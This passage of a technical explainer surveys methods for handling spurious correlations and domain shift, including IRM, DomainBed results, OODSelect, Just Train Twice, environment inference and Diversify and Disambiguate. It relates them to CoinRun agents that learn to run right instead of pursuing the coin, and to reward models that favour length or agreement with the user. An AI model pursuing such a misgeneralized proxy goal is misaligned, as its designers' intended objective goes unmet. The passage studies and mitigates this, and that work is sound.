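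We can infer little from this result about typical image or game tasks. The spurious feature in the construction is easy to detect because its correlation with the label visibly changes. Finding the core feature is harder, but ordinary networks often do so anyway, as the Waterbirds experiments with grey backgrounds showed. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a worst case and list conditions that make the problem tractable, such as when only a few variables matter or the spurious correlations visibly change between environments. They consider Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST close to the second condition.

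### How many environments are enough for similar ones?

A less demanding goal is to do well in most new environments of the same kind, not every conceivable one. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the training environments are a random sample from a larger population, and that at least one available rule has an error comfortably below a threshold $\tau$, such as 30 percent, throughout that population. They assume nothing about causes or how the environments are related.

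Their answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. The available rules shatter a set of environments if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some rule has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on the first part and above $\tau$ on the second, where $\alpha$ is a margin. The dimension $s$ is the size of the largest set the rules can shatter. When $s$ is large, a rule's success in some environments is weak evidence of its success in the others. The dimension is 1 when all the environments are sufficiently similar.

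Dwork and colleagues choose the rule whose largest error in any training environment is lowest, which is also the idea behind group DRO. After training on $n$ environments, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which this rule's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{s \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that no method can do much better in general, so the number of environments needed is roughly proportional to $s$. The dimension $s$ is never much larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, and can be much smaller.

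Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes average error, so it can pick a rule that does badly in some environments. Suppose one rule has an error of 30 percent in every environment, while another has no errors in half of the environments and an error of 50 percent in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25 percent.

This guarantee is more encouraging than the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because it covers only new environments from the same population. If every level generator in that population puts the coin at the right end, an agent that ignores the coin and runs right meets the guarantee. Sampling more generators makes it more certain that the agent will do well on the next one, but provides no evidence about levels where the coin is elsewhere.

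## What do domain generalization benchmarks show?

Researchers can't determine from theory alone how often comparing environments helps with real data, so they also test it on benchmarks. On these benchmarks, IRM and similar methods do about as well in new environments as ordinary training (ERM). IRM has had a clear advantage only on Coloured MNIST, and only when researchers used data from the test environment to choose its settings. But most of these benchmarks are poor tests of whether a method removes spurious features, because relying on those features still helps on the test data. The benchmarks also test predictions rather than an agent's goals.

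### DomainBed

For years, researchers tested new methods with datasets, networks and amounts of tuning that varied from paper to paper. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. It contains seven image datasets, each with three to six environments. Researchers train on all but one environment, measure accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment. In one round with the PACS dataset, for example, they train on photos, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches.

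For each method and hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$). They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of ERM and IRM when the researchers chose among the 20 models using only data from the training environments.

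| Dataset | How the environments differ | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | Source of the photos | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 46.1 | 47.6 |
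| DomainNet | Six styles, such as infographics | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 65.4 |

IRM's lower average comes almost entirely from DomainNet, where its results also varied a lot between repetitions. On the other six datasets, the averages are nearly the same, at 70.9 percent for ERM and 70.6 percent for IRM.

The published study compared fourteen methods, including V-REx and group DRO (an earlier preprint had nine). CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the learned features across environments, had the best average accuracy, at 67.5 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their tables, where it led by 1.8 points under a different method of selecting models, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM under any of the selection methods.

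Ties are so common because most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as when the penalty weight is close to zero. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Using a 50-layer network rather than an 18-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test environment

After 20 training runs, someone has to pick one of the 20 models. In ordinary machine learning, developers pick the one that does best on held-out data resembling the test data, but in domain generalization they are not supposed to have such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three ways of choosing:

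- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model that does best on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each of them. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains with them on all the training environments.
- Oracle selection picks the model that does best on a sample from the test environment. The researchers include it to learn what a method could achieve, and warn that it is not a valid way to compare methods.

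The ranking on Coloured MNIST depends on this choice. The last two columns give accuracy when the hidden environment is the one where colour matches the label only 10 percent of the time.

| Way of choosing the model | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, colour reversed | IRM, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 51.5 | 52.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
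| Oracle | 57.8 | 67.7 | 28.7 | 58.5 |

With training-domain validation, both methods are right about 10 percent of the time in the reversed environment, the same as a rule that follows colour. This is because colour matches the label 90 and 80 percent of the time in the two training environments, so a model that follows colour scores 85 percent on the validation data, compared with 75 percent for a model that reads the digit perfectly. Even if one of the 20 IRM runs had learned to ignore colour, training-domain validation would not have selected it.

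Leave-one-domain-out validation has the same bias, because a model that learns colour in one of these environments also does well in the other. Leaving out one of the two environments also gives IRM only one to train on, so it has nothing to compare. IRM's 23.1 percent has a standard error of 10.7 points, so the three repetitions must have differed widely.

The method can even favour models that have learned nothing. When the hidden environment is the one where colour matches the label 90 percent of the time, the 80 percent environment and the reversed one are left for training. A model that learns to use colour in one of these is right only 10 or 20 percent of the time in the other, while guessing is right half the time. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy in the two environments with the usual colours was 50.0 and 50.1 percent with this method, compared with 71.7 and 72.9 percent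 with training-domain validation.

With oracle selection, IRM leads by almost 30 points in the reversed environment. The penalty can therefore work, since some of the 20 settings produced a model that relied much less on colour. But the designer could identify that model only by testing it on images with reversed colours, and the reversal was supposed to be unknown. IRM's lead therefore depends on test data that a designer facing an unanticipated feature does not have.

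A few dozen labelled images from the reversed environment would be enough to distinguish a model that is right 58 percent of the time from one that is right 10 percent of the time, even if the designer didn't know that colour was the problem. But a designer who had such images could also train on them. When the reversed environment was one of the training environments, ordinary training reached 71.7 and 72.9 percent, close to the 75 percent that the digit allows. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a similar test with a fourth environment added to Coloured MNIST. When colour usually matched the label there too, the tested methods still did much worse in their worst environment than in a typical one, but the gap was much smaller when colour was usually wrong in the added environment.

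On the other six datasets, ERM beat IRM even with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing a model always requires an assumption about how the test data will relate to the training data, and that a method without a way of choosing is incomplete. By that standard, IRM is incomplete, since nobody has a principled way to set $\lambda$.

A benchmark that forbids oracle selection may still leak information about the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) points to pretrained networks as another source of leakage. Except on the two MNIST datasets, every DomainBed network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of similar objects.

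### Later benchmarks

Koh and colleagues released WILDS in 2021 to test methods on shifts that occur in practice. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital not in the training data. In another, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the environments differ in the demographic groups that the comments mention. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several studies suggesting that no specialized method consistently does better than ERM on DomainBed or WILDS.

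ERM++, which Teterwak and colleagues introduced in 2023, did substantially better than the 2021 ERM baseline. It keeps the ordinary objective but tunes settings that DomainBed had left fixed, such as the length of training and the network's starting weights. A new method that beats only the 2021 baseline may therefore owe its advantage to better tuning.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* identifies one theoretical advantage of specialized methods, which is that they are more robust than ERM to wrong labels in the training data. Such labels make ERM rely more on spurious features. This robustness helped in synthetic experiments, and it fits Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. But the paper finds no clear evidence that these methods outperform ERM on standard benchmarks.

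Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large comparison, in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and compared ERM with eight specialized methods, which did not include IRM. They chose all the models by training-domain validation.

The gains over ERM varied by task. Dong and colleagues describe them as marginal, which is accurate for judging sentiment, where the best method was right 66.6 percent of the time and ERM 65.6 percent. The gains were larger in detecting motor faults from vibration and sound, where a method called MOOSA reached 78.2 percent and ERM 69.9 percent. Another method, MBCD, beat ERM by five points at recognizing actions in kitchens from video and sound.

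The larger gains did not carry over reliably between tasks, though. MBCD did well on the kitchen task, but it did slightly worse than ERM on motor faults and about three points worse on sentiment. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since a model trained on data from the test environment detected 99.9 percent of motor faults.

These results favour starting with well-tuned ERM and a strong pretrained network if the designer expects ordinary changes, such as a new hospital or a different camera. A specialized method may add a few points, but it is hard to know in advance which one will.

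### Does the test data punish reliance on a spurious feature?

A method that removes spurious features can beat ERM only on data where those features mislead, and the usual benchmarks may not contain such data. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of change between environments. In a diversity shift, the test data contain new kinds of input, such as sketches when training used photographs. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes, as it does for colour in Coloured MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in their preprint that Coloured MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment clearly affects how images relate to labels. In the others, the environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image.

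Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a distribution shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* According to an earlier paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the main requirement is that the spurious correlation either reverses in the test data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

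A small example shows how weak that is. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and a core feature equals 1.5 times the label plus noise with a variance of 1. A spurious feature equals $m$ times the label plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1, and $m$ is 2 in training. The best linear classifier on the training data gives the two features weights of 1.5 and 2. For other values of $m$, its error rate is

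$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.5 \times 1.5 + 2m}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.9 - 0.8m),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A classifier that uses only the core feature has an error rate of $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 6.7 percent, whatever $m$ is.

| Strength $m$ of the spurious feature in the test data | Errors using both features | Errors using the core feature only |
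|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| −2 | 75.8% | 6.7% |

When $m$ falls to 1, the spurious feature has lost half its strength, but the classifier that uses it still makes fewer errors than the one that ignores it. On such a benchmark, a method that removed the spurious feature perfectly would score lower than ERM. The safer classifier scores higher only if $m$ falls below 0.75.

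Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. If doctors at a second hospital use chest tubes in the same way, the model would score well there by using the same shortcut. A test that exposes the shortcut would need X-rays of untreated patients, who are also the patients for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

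### Accuracy on the line

Researchers usually cannot measure $m$ in a real dataset, because they do not know what the spurious features are. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore use a pattern they can measure. When researchers test many models on a benchmark, the models that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually also more accurate on the shifted test data. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Formally, there is a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

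$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{train}}$ is accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that an improvement from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 51 percent.

Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues instead conclude that a benchmark with a strong positive pattern is misspecified, meaning it is unsuitable for testing whether models rely on spurious features. They prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions. In the example above with $m = -2$, a model that relies more on the spurious feature does better in training and worse in the test.

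They checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most were misspecified in this sense. They list the few that were not, and recommend looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the usual correlations. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduling assistant, which kept booking restaurants after COVID-19 began, would fail a test on such a dataset.

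The audit changes how we should interpret the DomainBed averages. On a misspecified dataset, a tie with ERM is no evidence that IRM fails to remove spurious features, and scoring slightly below ERM could even mean that it succeeds. Few of the benchmark datasets test these methods fairly. Coloured MNIST is the clearest fair test because it has a clear reversal, and IRM failed there whenever the researchers chose models without using the test environment.

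### Reversals hidden in the average

A spurious feature may mislead models on many examples in a test set, even if it helps on average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such examples. For each of several datasets, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models with many different architectures and settings. They recorded each model's accuracy on the training distribution and whether it classified each test example correctly. They searched for a subset of test examples on which the models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse.

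Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each of the $d$ test examples a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. To find a subset of about $S$ examples, it minimizes

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d} \ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{train}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{test}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_{j} s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{test}}^{\,s}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples and the correlation is across models. The second term keeps the subset close to the desired size. The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

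| Test set | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones. This is the only dataset in which the reversed subset clearly makes up more than half of the test data.

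The researchers may have chosen the examples to produce the result they report. Suppose two models are tested on 100 images. Both get the same 60 right and the same 10 wrong, only the better model gets another 20 right, and only the worse model gets the last 10 right. The better model is then right on 80 images and the worse one on 70. If we remove the 20 that only the better model got right, it is right on 60 of the remaining 80 and the worse model on 70. The models' ranking is therefore reversed on four fifths of the test set, although the images need not be unusual in any way.

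Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using separate models to select the examples and to measure the correlation. Chance disagreements between two models would not recur in hundreds of new ones. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. Random subsets had strongly positive correlations, so making the test set smaller does not by itself cause the reversal.

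They did not hold out any examples, however, so although the pattern held for new models on the same images, it might not hold for new images of the same kind. Wrong labels could also explain the pattern. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which the benchmark counts as an error. The researchers respond that the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. That is only partly reassuring, because almost every model gets those examples wrong, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Wrong labels could account for a small subset like the one in PACS, but they are unlikely to account for 77 percent of the X-rays.

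Some evidence suggests that the images in the subsets share meaningful features. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others were more like the training images, with the animal centred and in daylight. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the share of patients with certain lung conditions and with medical devices, as expected if models used cues like the chest tube. But most of the datasets have no records of such features, and the researchers could not reliably describe what the selected images had in common.

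OODSelect can therefore reveal a problem that an average hides, but it needs labelled test data that includes cases where the misleading feature fails. If every X-ray in the test set came from a hospital where the shortcut worked, there would be no such cases to find.

### From accuracy to goals

These benchmarks all test predictions, but choosing among CoinRun agents would be at least as hard. On Coloured MNIST, validation data from the training environments favoured the wrong model. Tests on the original CoinRun levels would favour neither goal, because pursuing either one earns the same reward. A designer could test all 20 agents thoroughly on those levels and still have to choose between the goals at random.

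Average scores can also mislead when the coin does move. Suppose a researcher tests a thousand agents that all run right but differ in how well they avoid monsters and lava. The more skilled agents would earn more in training, and they would probably also bump into more of the moved coins because they survive longer. Armstrong and colleagues gave this explanation for their agent's small lead over a script. The thousand agents' training and test scores would lie roughly on a line, and the researcher might conclude that better training leads to better generalization, even though every agent had learned the wrong goal.

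Langosco and colleagues avoid this mistake by separately counting the levels in which an agent reached the end without the coin. This works because the count rises as the agent gets better at running right. But a researcher would not think to count such levels without suspecting that the agent might be heading for the end.

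## What if neither the feature nor the environments are labelled?

Developers often have a single pool of training data with no labels for the spurious feature or the environments. Some methods guess the missing groups from a first model's mistakes. They help on several benchmarks, but only if some training examples contradict the spurious feature, and researchers usually tune them with group labels. These methods also need a further assumption, because pooled data alone cannot reveal which features are spurious. Developers can also train several models that fit the data in different ways and let a person choose between them. This can work even if the correlation is complete in the training data, but it needs unlabelled examples in which the correlation fails. An agent could also ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, although agents in CoinRun tended to ask too late.

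### Just Train Twice

A model that relies on the background will misclassify many waterbirds on land, so its mistakes are a clue to which training images are exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method on this clue:

1. Train an ordinary model, but stop early, before it memorizes the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong in an error set $E$.
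3. Train a second model on all the data, with each example in $E$ counting $k$ times as much as the others.

The second model therefore minimizes

$$k\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

None of these steps uses group labels. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy (%) with that of ordinary training (ERM) and of group DRO, which used group labels for the training data. In CivilComments, the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group.

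| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, the method closed 75 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well there as group DRO.

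On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19 percent of it. Based on the rates Liu and colleagues report, about half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background is not misleading. The first model probably missed these because waterbirds are rare in the training data. They still helped, because removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7 percent. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference. The method thus seems to work by rebalancing the groups, and it matters little which images it picks from each.

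If the first model trains for too long or too short a time, its mistakes are little help in identifying the groups. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and $k$ by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and 40.6 percent on CelebA, both below ERM in the table. Only 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9 percent on Waterbirds. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups.

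### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a first model, which they call the reference model. They keep it fixed and search for the division of the training data that violates invariance most. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the algorithm adjusts these probabilities to maximize a version of the IRMv1 penalty:

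$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|.$$

IRM trains a model on given environments to reduce this penalty, whereas this step keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to increase it. The last step is to train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows why this can work. Suppose the reference model uses only colour, which is wrong for 15 percent of the pooled examples. Creager and colleagues prove that the most extreme division then puts all the examples where colour matches the label in one environment and all the others in the second. The best prediction for a colour signal of 1 is 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second, while the digit is right 75 percent of the time in both. This gives IRM a much clearer signal to discard colour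 than the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues built by hand, where the best predictions from colour were 0.8 and 0.6.

On the actual images, this method reached a test accuracy of 68.4 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for IRM with the hand-built environments and 13.8 percent for ERM. The lead over IRM is about the size of the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3 percent with ERM, 78.7 percent with group DRO using inferred environments, and 84.6 percent with group DRO using the true groups.

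These results depend on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. On Waterbirds, the method worked better when the reference model had not finished training, probably because networks learn easy features such as background colour first. On Coloured MNIST, when more than 20 percent of the labels were flipped, ERM relied on colour and the inferred environments worked at least as well as the hand-built ones. When fewer than 10 percent were flipped, ERM learned the digit, and inferring environments from the ERM model made the final model worse. A designer who does not know the spurious feature cannot easily tell which case applies.

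Tuning raises the same difficulty as in Just Train Twice. Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier work had tuned using some validation data, so they describe their results as optimistic. On CivilComments, they tuned directly for worst-group accuracy.

Both methods also need training data in which the spurious feature sometimes fails to predict reward. In the original CoinRun levels, a model that predicts reward from the agent's position makes no mistakes, so the error set and the environment in which position and reward disagree are both empty.

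### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that even unlimited pooled data with plenty of exceptions do not determine which features are spurious, so the problem is not only the choice of reference model.

Their argument compares two ways of generating the same dataset. The first is the one behind Coloured MNIST, where the digit matches the label 75 percent of the time and colour matches it 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the environment. In the second, colour is the core feature and matches the label 85 percent of the time. The digit is now spurious, and matches the label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 70 percent in the other. If the two environments are equally large and someone mixes them together, both processes produce these proportions:

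| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Digit does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Any algorithm that sees only the pooled examples must treat the two cases alike, so it will pick the wrong feature in at least one of them. Environment labels make the cases easy to tell apart, because colour's reliability varies between environments in the first case and the digit's varies in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative explanation exists for any pooled dataset in which the spurious features are related to the label.

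They also built the second dataset with real images. The table gives test accuracy (%) when the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Digit is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

ERM learns to rely on colour in both datasets because colour is the better predictor overall. Environment inference then treats colour as spurious, which is right in the first dataset but badly wrong in the second. Its success on Coloured MNIST therefore depended on the assumption that whatever ordinary training learns first is spurious, which happened to be true there.

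*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) contains a matching result for graph data, where two methods that inferred environments did worse than ordinary training.

### What extra information would be enough?

Lin and colleagues suggest using information that comes with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method uses only this information to divide the data, and learns the division that most clearly exposes the model's reliance on unstable features. It succeeds under two main conditions. The core features must have the same relation to the label under every division based on the extra information, and every spurious feature's relation to the label must change under at least one. If either condition fails, the method drops a core feature or keeps a spurious one.

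The first condition rules out dividing the examples by their labels. It also rules out assigning each example freely to an environment, as Creager and colleagues do. An algorithm with that much freedom can make any imperfect feature look unstable, including the core one.

In a simulation, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time, while the spurious feature did so 99.9 percent of the time in the first half of the period and 70 percent in the second. The researchers tested each model under four different strengths of the spurious correlation. Their method, given only the time of each example, had a worst accuracy of 85.4 percent across these tests, almost the same as IRM given the correct division into environments. The worst accuracy was 57.3 percent for ERM and 16.8 percent for environment inference.

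The extra information can help even if it doesn't name the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the task was to recognize smiles and the spurious feature was gender. They withheld the gender labels but supplied other attributes, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one attribute, worst-case accuracy was 47.6 percent, the same as for ERM. It rose to 63.5 percent with four attributes and 67.3 percent with seven, compared with 75.0 percent for IRM with environments based on gender. Presumably some of the attributes were closely enough related to gender to stand in for it.

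### Several labellers instead of several environments

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the core factors behind human preferences can be identified without any measurement of the spurious ones, such as response length. This is consistent with the impossibility proof above because it relies on having several human labellers and knowing which labeller gave which score, so the data are not really pooled.

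In their model, a response has hidden factors $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, and labeller $k$ uses only a subset $A_k$ of them. The labeller's score is a weighted sum of those factors plus noise:

$$R_k=\sum_{i\in A_k} W_i^{(k)} Z_i+\varepsilon_k.$$

If one labeller uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. The theorem gives conditions under which the shared factors are identifiable as a group, although not necessarily one by one. The main conditions are that the scores are linear in the factors and that the labellers' weights vary in as many independent directions as there are factors. The shared factors are the core ones only if every labeller uses all of the core factors and no spurious factor influences every labeller.

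The last assumption is the hardest to accept. If every labeller has even a slight preference for length, the method will count length as a core factor. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone considers is indistinguishable from a true one. The other assumption can fail too, since a single labeller who never checks facts would remove accuracy from the shared factors.

Their experiments leave this theorem untested because they cover only an easier case, in which the developers have measured the spurious factor. In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to responses so that agreeing with the user predicted the preferred answer 80 percent of the time. As they weakened and then reversed this link in the test data, the lowest accuracy was 63 percent for their reward model and 47 percent for an ordinary one. It is still unknown how well the version without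 measurements works on real preferences.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

All the methods so far produce a single model. If the training data fit two rules equally well, it may be better to learn both and choose later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a network that has a shared body and several output layers, called heads. In the paper's example, all the cows are photographed on grass and all the camels on sand. One head could learn to recognize the animal and another the ground. A person could then choose between them by labelling one picture of a cow in the desert.

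Training uses labelled examples, on which every head should be right, and unlabelled examples from the situations where developers will use the model. On the unlabelled examples, the heads should make independent predictions. The objective for heads $f_1,\dots,f_H$ is

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D(f_i).$$

Here $L$ is the error on the labelled data. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's on the unlabelled data. The last term, $D$, discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled example the same label.

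Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because the second head could use the same feature as the first and give the opposite answer. Suppose two heads each predict "waterbird" for half of the unlabelled images. Their mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero if the second head agrees with the first on half of the images in each class the first predicts. This happens when one head uses the bird, the other uses the background, and each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

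To choose a head, Lee and colleagues label the images on which the heads disagree most and keep the most accurate head. With two heads and two possible labels, one head must be wrong on any image where they disagree. In a test with pairs of images, labelling one such image was enough to choose correctly, while labelling images at random took about 32 labels.

The researchers removed every exception to the correlation from the training data of several benchmarks. They used the original validation images or texts, without labels, to make the heads differ. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

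| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| ERM | 7.0 | 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4 | 71.5 |

The comparison is uneven because only the last method used the unlabelled data and the 16 labels for choosing a head. Lee and colleagues therefore gave labelled examples to two other methods, including last-layer retraining. Their method did better with 4 labels than either of these did with 128. Training two ordinary networks and choosing the better one gave only 36.0 percent on Waterbirds, presumably because both had learned the background.

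The method also depends less on group labels for tuning. On the usual Waterbirds data, its worst-group accuracy was 81.0 percent when the researchers tuned it for average accuracy, compared with 62.5 percent for Just Train Twice. On CelebA it reached only 55.0 percent however they tuned it, well below the 81.1 percent that Just Train Twice reached when tuned with group labels.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

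The original Waterbirds validation set is ideal for Diversify and Disambiguate because bird and background are independent in it. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the spurious feature matched the core one in the unlabelled data. Diversify and Disambiguate worked best when the two matched half of the time, while a related method that rewards disagreement directly worked best when they never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the match rate moved away from each method's optimum.

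Suppose bird and background match in 75 percent of the unlabelled images. The two correct rules then have a mutual information of about 0.13, so training can lower the penalty by replacing one of them with another rule. A designer who doesn't know the spurious feature can't check this percentage. If the two features always match in the unlabelled data as well, the two rules make the same prediction on every image, so disagreement between the heads can't separate them, and both methods do no better than chance.

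Knowledge of the spurious feature can enter a test unnoticed, as Lee and colleagues' work on X-rays of collapsed lungs shows. The spurious feature is again the chest tube, or drain. The method slightly improved detection in patients without a drain, raising the area under the curve (a standard measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy patients) from 0.717 to 0.737. But the researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew about drains.

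The core feature may also be missing from all the heads, in which case labelling afterwards cannot select it. In another experiment, each input combined four small pictures, and all four predicted the label perfectly in training. When only the hardest picture predicted the label, the best head was right 51.5 percent of the time with two heads and 53.4 percent with four. A model trained specifically on that picture reached 68.7 percent. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two hypotheses. They also found that the choice of network and pretraining had a large effect, as the second-best choice scored up to 20 points lower than the best.

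### Two candidate rewards for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent's goal. After training on the usual CoinRun levels, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each, without reward information. The ACE algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from the original levels and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

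A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, with no human input. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right candidate, which is one bit of feedback. This second agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels with moved coins.

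| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent pursuing the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

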